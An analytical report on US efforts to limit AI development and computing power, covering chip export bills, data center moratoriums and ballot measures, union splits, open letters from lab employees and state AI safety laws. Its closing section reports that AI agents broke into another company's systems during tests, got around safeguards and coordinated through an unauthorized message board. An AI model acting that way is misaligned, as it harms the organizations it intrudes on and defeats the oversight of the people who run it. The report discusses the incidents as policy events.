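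Congress also passed a law to speed up domestic construction while leaders were negotiating the chip bills. Trump signed it on 3 December, the day Scott gave his approval. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that the administration expects the law to enable more data centers and help the country compete with China. Two Democratic senators were among its sponsors, and the House passed it 249–176. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* reports that it cuts the deadline for filing certain environmental lawsuits from six years to 150 days. The House total doesn't show how each supporter of the chip bills voted, but both efforts had enough support to advance at the same time.

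The permitting law does burden some American companies. Data-center developers will have to report their energy use to the government and pay for power lines and other grid upgrades, which one consulting firm estimates could cost up to $6 billion a year. Congress accepted these burdens to protect other electricity customers. To pass a compute cap, it would have to accept burdens for a less visible benefit and slow the development that the permitting law is meant to speed up.

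Some supporters of chip controls might accept legal obligations for frontier AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kasanmascheff describes a revised outline that Trahan published in November. Under it, the federal government would set minimum safeguards for powerful AI models, and states could generally enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Such standards would regulate how developers manage risk without capping the computing they use.

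The export votes don't test Sabatier's prediction that these allies would split over a domestic cap, because none of those votes required members to choose between slowing AI and staying ahead of China.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials object to the chip bills as a whole. After news of the Senate package in July, Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026). In November, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the espionage allegations were unfounded and meant to smear China. His colleague Mao Ning called such stories a pretext for a technological blockade, according to a translation in alimcforever's essay.

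China's objections don't show that it would refuse a cap that also bound the United States. But the argument that wins votes in Congress is that America must keep China behind. That gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust tools such as a chip registry in a treaty, because they would first have seen them used to deny China chips.

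## How voters and states have acted on data centers

While Congress worked on chip sales to China, governors, local councils and voters were restricting data centers inside the United States. In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters sided with limits in all but one of more than 40 local ballot measures. Those measures dealt with electricity, water, land and local control. A bill in Congress would stop data center construction nationwide until lawmakers regulate AI itself.

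### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as its only sponsor. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

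The ban in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that meets either of two tests. The first is whether the site develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second is whether it has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its components with liquid. A site below 20 megawatts could therefore still be covered under the first test. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which draws more than 25 megawatts, would probably meet both.

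The ban would apply to new buildings, upgrades, and work already under way. Owners of existing data centers might not be able to replace old chips with faster ones. The bill would therefore limit the growth of computing power more directly than a ban on new buildings alone.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
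- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The moratorium has no expiry date, so it would continue if Congress met only some of the conditions.

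The export clause would ban the sale of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, combine government approval of AI products with guarantees for workers and a local veto over data centers, so the clause would probably stop most such exports at first, including those to American allies. By contrast, the sponsors of the chip bills in the defense package want to keep chips from China while allies go on buying them.

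*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill's findings cite AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Ocasio-Cortez's statement starts with surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The bill's long list of conditions offers something to many groups but also gives opponents many things to object to. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, though President Trump could still veto the bill.

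### Governors of both parties

New York was the first state to act. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order on 14 July. Until July 2027, the state must deny permits to proposed hyperscale AI data centers, the largest kind, unless they pass a review of their environmental and economic effects. The order overtook a stricter moratorium that the legislature had passed in June. *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (Thibault, 2026) describes the halt as lasting until the state sets formal rules for such projects.

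Maine's legislature had also passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

Republican governors have mostly acted on costs and local control. In Texas, Greg Abbott paused all new data-center connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues of More Perfect Union, an outlet that campaigns against corporate power. Companies might still be able to build during the pause if they generated their own electricity. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed in December 2025 to let local governments refuse large data centers and to stop utilities from charging residents for them. Other Republicans have protected the industry. In 2024, Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a bipartisan bill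 that would have halted tax breaks for data centers, according to *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard — and Democrats pounce*, a conservative opinion piece in Blaze Media.

Local limits spread faster than state ones. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums in March, and Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had moratoriums or bans before the midterms. Both sources favor limits and may have counted differently, but some of the fivefold difference is probably real growth.

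Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Such counts can rise without people becoming more hostile. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch acknowledged in WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that more construction may simply mean more communities have a project to react to.

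### Counting the November ballot measures

News reports differ on how many data center measures were on the ballot on 3 November. Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* reports that the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41, and that voters favored limits in 40 of them. CNBC also gives a total of 41. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 47, and Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that restrictions had won in 44 of the 45 places that had finished counting. FOX 2 Detroit also reports 44 approvals but calls the firm Rosebud Consulting.

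More Perfect Union also reports 47 measures and 44 approvals, but in the same article Slade and colleagues say that eight measures were still awaiting results. That would leave at most 39 decided, fewer than the 44 reported approvals. The article may combine an early count with a later one. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* attributes an earlier total of 45 to the website Data Centers on the Ballot.

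| Count | Measures | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia, from Talking Points Memo | 41 | 10 | 40 for limits, 1 against |
| Redbud Consulting, from Associated Press | 47 | 12 | 44 for limits, 1 against, 2 unfinished |
| More Perfect Union | 47 | 10 | 44 for limits, 1 against |
| Data Centers on the Ballot, from Engadget, early on 4 November | 45 | 10 | 33 for limits, 6 more likely, 1 against, 5 without results |

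Ballotpedia and Redbud probably used different rules for which measures to include, since Redbud's list covers two more states. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, also reports the number 47, but in an unrelated count of the data-center measures voters had decided over the whole year. Voters favored limits in 46 of those. The exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota.

Slade and colleagues put the total number of votes at 265,967, an average of about 5,700 per measure, with 77% for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans voted in the 2022 midterms, so even at that turnout, fewer than three voters in a thousand would have voted on these measures.

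### What the measures do

Caps on electrical demand were the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that these caps are typically set at 25 megawatts, which allows conventional data centers and excludes the largest ones. Critics say such thresholds are hard to measure and rely on outdated figures for average facility size.

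Other measures range from outright bans to questions that only advise officials. One of the strictest, in Kansas, places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) reports that residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted in the spring to take control over large tax incentives.

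| Type | Place | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Alhambra, California | 82% for |
| Outright ban | Hubbard, Ohio | 77% for |
| Outright ban | Urbana, Ohio | 76% for |
| 180-day moratorium | Oxford County, Maine | 76% for |
| Voter approval of large tax-incentive districts | Port Washington, Wisconsin | 66% for |
| Advice to officials to restrict data centers | Morgan, Illinois | 88% for |
| Question on whether there is support for data centers | Downe Township, New Jersey | 87% against |

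Many approved projects can continue despite these votes, because state law often protects developers that already have permits. National Law Review adds that existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents with less new competition. Their owners could therefore profit as bootleggers do in Yandle's theory, but that doesn't show they pushed for the limits. The industry's Data Center Coalition has warned that moratoriums will cost communities tax revenue.

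The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, because local votes often begin with a petition and are most likely where a project has provoked residents or organizers are active. But the 77% who voted for limits is close to the roughly three-quarters of voters nationwide who told pollsters they would oppose a data center in their community, so selection may not have skewed the results much. The comparison is loose, because opposing one data center is easier than banning all of them.

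Organizing a whole state is harder than organizing a town. An Ohio group needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July to put a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts on the ballot. The proposal didn't qualify, though it may return. In Harwood, a town of about 800 people, an organizer needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days.

Harwood shows that a campaign can fail even after an easy start. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that residents learned of a large project by the company Applied Digital in September 2025, less than a month before construction began. The ballot measure would have required extra review of large industrial developments, but about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected it after the mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against it. A councilman warned that the developer might seek to remove its site from the town, taking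 the tax revenue with it. The measure's organizer also blamed the ballot wording, saying "even I would've voted no". One small town's vote can't show which reason mattered most, but the result fits Collingridge's point that limits become harder to impose once people depend on what they would restrict.

### Governors elected on moratorium pledges

Democrats Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia won governorships after calling for statewide pauses on data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, as another supporter of a pause. In Wisconsin, David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then endorsed one after his Republican opponent had pressed him to take a harder line.

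Counts of winning candidates for governor who supported bans or moratoriums vary as much as counts of ballot measures. More Perfect Union found six winners who supported a moratorium, four of whom took the office from Republicans. Data Center Watch found that 12 of 34 winners supported bans or moratoriums, according to the Associated Press, and that 32 supported stronger regulation of some kind. The count of 12 may include candidates who would accept a ban only in some places.

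These pledges may lead to laws milder than a moratorium. Ruddock reports that Hinojosa wanted a pause until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. After the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that he was discussing disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support and protection for other electricity customers.

Slade and colleagues also count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who ran on a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. This count alone can't show that the position helped them, because it leaves out candidates who made the same promise and lost. Even a high success rate might only mean that Democrats made the promise in districts they were already likely to win.

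The midterm exit poll gives some idea of how much the issue mattered to voters. SSRS surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026). Associated Press reported that about a quarter of voters called AI data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, well below the shares for corruption or the cost of living. NBC and CNBC reported that 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major" factor. If both figures come from the same question, about 31% chose "major", and headlines could make the issue look minor or dominant depending on which figure they used.

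Voters can also call an issue important without it changing their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted as "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. A Republican campaign memo, quoted by Truthout, had called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", which is evidence that party strategists feared the issue. But Democrats also gained in races where other issues mattered more, so Brown might have won without the attacks.

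The election results partly contradict the prediction that early limits would win few votes. Candidates campaigned on data centers and won, but voters were already paying higher electricity bills and could see the buildings. Healy and Malhotra's finding about prevention concerns harm that people have been spared, so these elections don't show whether it holds for a catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

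### Ranchers, ratepayers and populists

In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986 after promising to fight data centers. He told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere worried about losing their water. Stephen Sanders, a Republican who helped found a protest group in Lubbock, gave similar reasons for opposing data centers. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices after two elections in which data centers were an issue. Peter Hubbard, who won a seat in 2025, told WIRED that affordability was the main concern he heard and data centers "a very close second".

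Environmental activists belong to this alliance too. Will Lawrence, who helped found the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a congressional seat in Michigan on a platform that included a moratorium. Daily Kos' *A new unifying issue* (2025) notes that opponents tend to talk about electricity bills more than climate change, even where officials want to keep coal plants open to supply data centers. It compares these campaigns to rural resistance to wind and solar farms, where residents also resent powerful companies changing their landscape, so some of the climate activists' allies on data centers could oppose them on renewable energy.

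Right-wing populists oppose data centers for other reasons. The Blaze article connects data centers to surveillance, censorship and the loss of farmland, and urges Republicans to take up the cause before Democrats claim it. These groups don't need to agree on AI to vote for the same zoning rule. By Sabatier's standard, they may be a temporary alliance rather than a coalition with shared beliefs.

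### Why unions disagree

Members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) wire data centers, which provide close to half of the work of its Local 26, near Washington, D.C., according to *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026). In The Iola Register's *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*, a leader of the local writes that members' annual hours rose from about 14 million a decade ago to 28 million in 2025. Experienced electricians earn $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits. Don Slaiman, the local's political coordinator, speaks in favor of new projects at council meetings and calls the opposition from both parties "a fever". Most of the data centers the local has built serve cloud storage, banking and streaming, so a general ban would take away work that has little to do with frontier AI.

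Other construction unions take the same view. In *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*, Aracich (2026), president of Long Island's building trades council, writes that New York's moratorium ignores existing safeguards and puts the region at a disadvantage.

Unions outside construction have less to gain from data centers. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation in Michigan, which represents more than 22,000 workers, called for a moratorium in July. Its president, Ian Robinson, said in WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) that most members work in other sectors and get no benefit from construction, "but they sure as hell pay the cost". In Nevada, some unions want more data centers and others want a moratorium, but the disagreement hadn't yet caused a major split, according to *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026).

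Olson expected business to lose some of its advantage on national questions because organized labor would oppose it. On data centers, however, the unions with the most at stake side with the developers. Their members gain wages immediately, while members of other unions share the costs with everyone else. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that building-trades unions could still ally with opponents by using the backlash to demand job protection and a share of the profits. The Moratorium Act takes a similar approach by requiring union jobs and prevailing wages at future data centers. But electricians would lose work as soon as the ban began and could not be sure when Congress would lift it.

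### Whether progressive leadership drives conservatives away

Local alliances might weaken if voters came to see data-center limits as a progressive cause. The Moratorium Act has no Republican sponsor, and a conservative farmer can oppose a nearby project without supporting the Act's much broader demands for shared wealth and environmental protection. The gap between Democrats and Republicans may also be growing. It was 12 points in Gallup's March poll and 30 in Quinnipiac's September poll, although differences between the polls may explain some of the increase.

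The local results suggest that the alliances have so far survived national politics. Restrictions won by about three to one on the same day as a bitter partisan election, and Crowley's Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft on data centers. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and Ruddock reports that they all passed. The organizer in the Daily Kos article used Sanders's language about "oligarchs" and still received invitations from groups on the left and right.

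Another explanation for the party gap, from the Blaze article, is that Trump's support for data centers has silenced conservatives who would otherwise object. If so, little would change if Sanders withdrew from the campaign. An experiment could help separate these explanations by describing the same moratorium to everyone and randomly naming Sanders, a Republican or a local farmer as its sponsor.

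### Would these voters limit AI itself?

CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. This gives supporters of AI limits some reason for hope, but it doesn't show that fear of AI caused the opposition, because distrust of technology companies could cause both the fear and the opposition.

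The measures mostly do not distinguish AI from other computing. A 25-megawatt cap, for example, would apply equally to a data center that streams films and one that trains frontier models.

Companies could meet many local objections without slowing AI. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked for clear rules on how the industry builds. A developer that paid for its own power lines, recycled its water and hired union labor might satisfy most of its neighbors, which would leave supporters of a frontier AI limit with fewer allies. The Moratorium Act is meant to prevent such separate deals by keeping the ban in place until every condition is met. But groups that got what they wanted would still have a reason to push for ending the ban early.

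### Where the construction would go

Someone who wants to slow AI needs total data center construction to fall, and the ballot results don't measure that. Counts of blocked projects don't either, since a company may move a project after losing one site.

Investors expect both delays and relocation. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US capacity growth, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. If companies moved half of that capacity to other states, the country's planned growth would fall by about 22% while the moratoriums lasted. Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to divide the country into places that accept data centers and places that don't. In the exit poll, support for data centers was higher in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi than elsewhere.

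Companies can't instantly move to another state. EC&M names the supply of power and skilled workers as the main obstacles to construction, and both vary by location. EC&M also described Texas as a possible new hub for AI, before Texans elected a governor who wants a moratorium. If enough large states adopted limits together, relocation would become slower and more expensive, and the limits might reduce the growth of compute even though most of their supporters had other aims.

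Companies could also build abroad. The Moratorium Act's export clause addresses this by denying American hardware to countries without similar laws, but towns and states cannot do the same.

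## Who has publicly asked for limits on frontier AI

People who sign a statement about frontier AI have at least considered the subject, while people can vote against a data center without having any opinion on frontier AI. But signing takes little effort, and drafters who want signers from left and right may leave out whatever would divide them. Five public commitments drew attention in the United States between October 2025 and September 2026. Their signers agree that someone should restrain AI developers, but none of the five includes a call for a cap on compute.

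### A prohibition that doesn't mention chips

The Future of Life Institute launched the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

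The text doesn't explain who would decide whether scientists agree, or how a government would recognize a superintelligence project before it succeeded. Nobody can know exactly what a training run will produce, but an inspector can count the chips beforehand, so enforcing the prohibition would probably require limits on compute. The signers were not asked to endorse such limits.

The signers also interpret the text differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If scientists judged superintelligence safe, Russell could support building it without contradicting himself, but Moore might still object.

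*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition and adds many other demands. It was drafted in New Orleans in late January, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy (2026). The coalition announced its 34 principles on 4 March, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and developers could not build AI that copies itself, improves itself autonomously or resists shutdown. Independent reviewers would examine highly autonomous systems before development began. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties. Other principles concern children, privacy, monopolies and work. None of the principles mentions chips, data centers or training compute.

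The signers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed, as did the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Ralph Nader, whom Wilson cites as a successful advocate for regulation. The organizations that signed include the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

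The list also includes the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, but not the electricians' union that builds data centers. The drafters left data centers out of the text, avoiding the issue that most divides unions.

Unions and churches could campaign for limits without first recruiting members, but signing the Declaration doesn't commit them to spend money or staff time. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, endorsed the Declaration's vision but wrote that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

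### Putting numbers on a prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft describes how governments could carry out a prohibition like the one in the Statement. Al Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button relies on similar tools, but MIRI wrote its proposal as treaty articles with numerical limits.

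The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s in computing power would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier, since better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap.

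The earlier assumptions about chip speed show how the two limits fit together:

- 16 chips × 10^15 operations × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 5.5 × 10^20 a day.
- At that rate, a run would pass 10^22 FLOP after about 18 days.
- It would need about 1,800 days, or nearly five years, to reach 10^24.

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule within weeks, but would need years to exceed the cap. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would exceed the cap in about 35 hours. Leading developers had already trained models above 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so the cap would prohibit the kind of training run their business depends on. People could keep using existing models.

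MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the Declaration, but most other signers have never said publicly whether they would accept a cap at this level.

### What candidates were willing to promise

More than 15 candidates had signed the AI Pact by August 2026. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. An offshoot of a group that campaigns against money in politics wrote the pact, with funding from a progressive political action committee. Its five promises include mandatory safety reviews for AI models, a dividend for workers from AI profits, and a right to sue over harm that models cause.

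On data centers, signers promise to oppose tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use. The pact doesn't call for a moratorium. One founder described the pact as a minimum that candidates close to labor unions could accept. Candidates could go further on their own, as Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Will Lawrence in Michigan did by calling for moratoriums.

Likely presidential candidates were more cautious that month. Axios reporters asked potential Democratic contenders about Sanders's proposed pause and whether they backed a data-center moratorium, but struggled to get direct answers (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). By December, the front-runners of both parties had drawn clear dividing lines, according to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026).

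### What people inside the laboratories asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 in early August (Willison). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

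The signers asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described this as a call for a slowdown. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, more accurately describes it as a request to prepare the means to slow development, without demanding their use yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The number of signatures therefore can't be used to determine how many employees wanted a slowdown that summer.

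According to the letter, competition keeps any company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two laboratories values racing while the other slows at 4 points, both slowing at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 1. Each laboratory gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed.

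A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing the better choice for both if inspectors caught every violator. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed two points. Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment.

Amodei gave inspection first place in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
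2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not want to halt training. The hardware restrictions he supports are for China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country.

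| Commitment | Main request | Compute or hardware | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | Not mentioned | Developers in general |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same prohibition, with off-switches, outside review and liability | Not mentioned | Developers in general |
| AI Pact | Safety reviews, a right to sue and a dividend for workers | Data centers' tax breaks and energy use | Companies under US law |
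| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Not in the request | Countries that join an international effort |
| Amodei's September essay | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on the pace | Chips and equipment for China | Companies in democracies, then other countries if possible |

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes one principle as letting the government block the release or internal training of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Another principle is a speed limit. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, describes it as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve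 future ones. The company could still add as many chips as it liked during that period.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* puts the new start in January 2027 and notes that Anthropic had released new frontier models and sold shares to the public earlier in November. The delay is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature, since the company may lose something by waiting, but it is voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

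### California's fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener tried to turn similar concerns into law in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. This requirement brought the bill closer to regulating hardware than any of the five commitments came.

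Supporters of the bill included Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and SAG-AFTRA, all of whom later signed the Declaration. Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Both chambers passed it by large margins.

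Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He also thought that it could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points to intense pressure on Newsom from the industry and leading Democrats.

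A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which also uses 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold can't have been the decisive objection. The burden on developers had changed. SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism. This suggests that a compute threshold is easier to pass when it triggers disclosure than when it can stop a release.

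New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with bipartisan majorities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois passed SB 315, the first law to require outside safety auditors, in 2026, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The auditor requirement had been one of the stricter parts of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed two years earlier. None of the three laws limits how much compute a developer may use.

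### Agreement on what Congress should not do

The widest alliance came together to defend the states' right to regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied this ban to $500 million in new broadband funding. Obsolete reports that if a state accepted any of that money and regulated AI, it would also have risked its share of an existing $42.5 billion program.

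Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general objected, as did the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and artists' rights, then abandoned it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the override.

Opposition to the override was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it once he had lost. Many opponents also cared little about frontier AI. A consultant who advised them told Obsolete that some of the Republicans were uneasy about special treatment for large technology companies and the others wanted to protect states' rights. Someone who wants Tennessee to protect its musicians from AI imitations has no particular reason to support a limit on training.

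The override's supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon, Newsom and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders among the opponents. Negotiators left the measure out of the bill. In December 2025, Trump, who could not cancel state AI laws by himself, signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

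Jay Obernolte promoted the ten-year override in the House, though he also said "We can't preempt something with nothing". The FRONTIER Act, which he proposed with Lori Trahan, is a compromise that would set a federal minimum and generally leave stricter state laws in place. Amodei also opposes a broad override, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. The groups that defeated the override only had to agree that Congress should leave state laws alone. To pass the FRONTIER Act, they would have to agree on minimum safeguards, and they have much less experience doing that.

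### What the summer's intrusions changed

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers behind the three state laws say the agents got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained access to three organizations' systems during security tests. These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

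The incidents changed what some influential people said. The two reasons Amodei gave for wanting to slow down were the Hugging Face attack and faster progress as AI helps to build AI. In September, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Ekonomist reports that the incidents also alarmed members of Congress who were working on AI laws.

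The attack is a weaker explanation for the employees' letter, because the organizers may have started before the attack. They had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, only weeks after it. Axios attributes the letter's momentum to a summer of rapid advances in AI capabilities.

By early December, the main federal response on frontier safety was voluntary. Rozen and Holland (2026), in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*, link the pressure on the administration to the intrusions. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the September accord included independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access. Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centers. He treated the incidents as a reason to have companies check their models, but not to limit the companies' computing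 power.

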